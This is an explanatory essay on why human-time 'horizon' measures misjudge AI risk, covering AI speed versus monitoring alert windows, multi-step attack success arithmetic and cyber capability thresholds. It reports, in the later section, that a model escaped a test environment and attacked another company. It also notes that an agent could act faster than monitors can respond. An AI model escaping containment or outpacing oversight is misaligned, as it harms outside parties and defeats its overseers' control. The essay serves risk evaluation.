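Some harms come from doing a short task many times. A person who needs ten minutes to write a convincing deceptive message can write 12,000 in a working year. Ten AI agents that take ten seconds per message can write as many in under three and a half hours. An AI with a ten-minute horizon for this work already has most of the dangerous ability, and raising its horizon to 27 hours would add little. Google DeepMind's exploratory threshold for manipulation concerns whether a model can substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations over the course of its interactions with them, and makes no reference to task length.

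Time horizons also leave out how fast the AI works, which matters to anyone trying to stop it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's own models during training and testing. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes when the system finds something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent that works five times as fast as a person could do five hours of human work in the hour these two steps can take.

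Defenders also need time to prepare for abilities that only a few companies' models have so far. According to AISI, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models in cyber ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its earlier tests. Users can easily bypass the safeguards on these models, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the shorter gap leaves defenders less time. If cyber horizons double every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the best closed models' horizons are 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. A model with half the horizon of the best one is therefore less than five months behind, even though it may sound much safer.

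### The elliptic-curve seeds

Risk can't be judged from human hours when no person has completed the task. For example, elliptic-curve cryptography protects much of the world's internet traffic, and widely used US standards for it rely on "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency supplied without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000. Some people suspected that the agency had chosen the numbers to create a backdoor. One of its employees recalled that they came from a joke phrase, but people searched for the phrase without success.

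Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model worked out in under half an hour that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, confirms in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (October 2026) that he reproduced the result.

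There is no sensible human time for this task. A person who already suspected a generator started from the clock might have needed only days, while someone looking for the joke phrase might never have finished. METR would have had no successful baseliner to time, so it would have had to guess the task's length, with or without hindsight. The half hour Anthropic reports is only Claude's running time.

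This particular discovery was reassuring, because an ordinary random number generator makes a backdoor much less plausible. But a model that can answer questions on which people have made no progress might also find old security flaws that people have missed. A time horizon wouldn't measure this ability unless the test included such a problem and someone had assigned it a length.

### When every step has to work

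Human hours overstate danger when a harmful plan depends on a long series of different steps. If a plan has ten steps and the AI succeeds at each with probability r, the whole plan succeeds with probability r^10:

| Reliability per step | Ten steps, one attempt each | Ten steps, one retry allowed per step |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 66% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.9% |

An AI that usually succeeds at each part would therefore usually fail at the whole. This can be hard to see from a time horizon. In the earlier example of a 27-hour horizon, the AI had an 80% chance of success on 5.4-hour tasks. Ten such tasks add up to 54 hours, for which the logistic curve predicts 35% success, about three times the 11% chance of completing ten separate steps at 80% each. The curve describes single projects, in which an agent can often repair earlier mistakes, and some of those projects suit the AI from beginning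 to end. Both advantages are smaller in a plan that requires ten unrelated skills.

This protection is fragile, as the retry column shows. If the AI can tell that a step has failed and try it again, and the attempts are independent, its chance of completing the plan at 80% reliability per step rises sixfold. The protection is much stronger when a failure can't be undone or nobody can tell that a step has failed until the end.

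AISI has tested a chain of this kind, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed all the steps in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. If every step were equally hard, Mythos Preview would have got past each one 98.4% of the time and GPT-5.5 96.3%, including any retries. A difference of about two percentage points per step would then be enough to double the success rate, although the true rates could be quite different because each model made only ten attempts.

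In both of AISI's simulated networks the attacker had already gained access, and nobody was defending them. In a real attack, a failed attempt might alert someone. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads the defenders to shut the attacker out with probability q. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who keeps trying until they succeed or are caught will succeed 67% of the time when defenders catch one failure in a hundred. That falls to 29% when defenders catch one in twenty, and 9% when they catch one in five. The 98% chance from 200 attempts therefore holds only for an attacker who can fail unnoticed. That is much more likely for someone decrypting a stolen file at home than for someone attacking a bank's login page.

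The hardest part of a plan may also be something that software can't do, such as obtaining materials, getting into a building or doing skilled physical work. Suppose one of the ten steps is like this and has a 5% chance of success with or without AI. Raising AI's reliability on the other nine from 80% to 99% raises the plan's chance of success from 0.7% to 4.6%, and no further improvement can take it above 5%. A forecast based only on the AI's horizon would miss that ceiling. But the chance still rises almost sevenfold, so a physical obstacle is not enough to dismiss the risk.

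### Early warnings and direct tests

AISI accepts that human time is an inexact predictor of what AI can do. It still uses the measure because it can draw trends from human timings and considers them more objective than other measures of difficulty. A model's time horizon changes long before the model passes a direct test of a dangerous ability. Until then, the direct test may produce only failures, which give a developer little idea of how much time is left.

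Suppose a developer decides that a cyber horizon of 40 hours would be dangerous, and sets an alarm at 10 hours. The developer would then have two doublings to prepare, which is 16 months at AISI's first estimate of the doubling time and a little over nine months at its second. Google DeepMind uses similar "alert thresholds", though they need not be in hours. It designs them to flag that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment, and it may adjust them if progress speeds up.

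An early-warning threshold should be set below the point of serious danger, so crossing it doesn't show that a model is dangerous. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the warning threshold for AI research.

Governments also need measures that ministers can understand. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes cyber ability in terms of a worker's skill level, and finds that models complete apprentice-level tasks 50% of the time, compared with just over 10% in early 2024. But an official who pictures an apprentice may forget that the AI can make thousands of attempts and work without stopping.

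The case for testing each threat directly is that human hours leave out most of what decides whether an attack works. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from a general goal. The threshold does not mention hours or workers. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out this level for its upcoming model Astra. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September further tests had convinced the company that Astra met the threshold, the first model to do so.

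A time horizon could have shown that Astra was better at cyber tasks than earlier models, but not whether it could defeat well-protected systems. AISI's tests couldn't have shown that either, because the test networks had no defenders.

Direct wording doesn't prevent disputes. In July, one of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown flaw and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who thought OpenAI had a lot to explain if this did not count as Critical. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI's wording refers to flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" systems, so one escape may not meet the threshold.

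Testers also can't let a model carry out a real catastrophe. For biological and chemical threats in particular, they have to test parts of the process and judge from the results whether the model could complete all of it. That judgment has the same weakness as a horizon, because a model might pass every partial test and still fail at a step nobody could test.

Direct test results also go out of date. AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack that no model had completed before, although Anthropic had not released a new model in between. A developer that tests only at each release could miss such a change.

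The two approaches work best together if evaluators use the horizon to decide when to test and the direct test to decide what to do. A fast-rising horizon justifies running an expensive test on defended systems sooner, but a short one is a poor reason to skip the test, especially for harms that need only short tasks or a single success. AISI is adding active defenses to its simulated networks. Running the same model with and without them would show how much its 6-in-10 success rate depended on the lack of active defenses.
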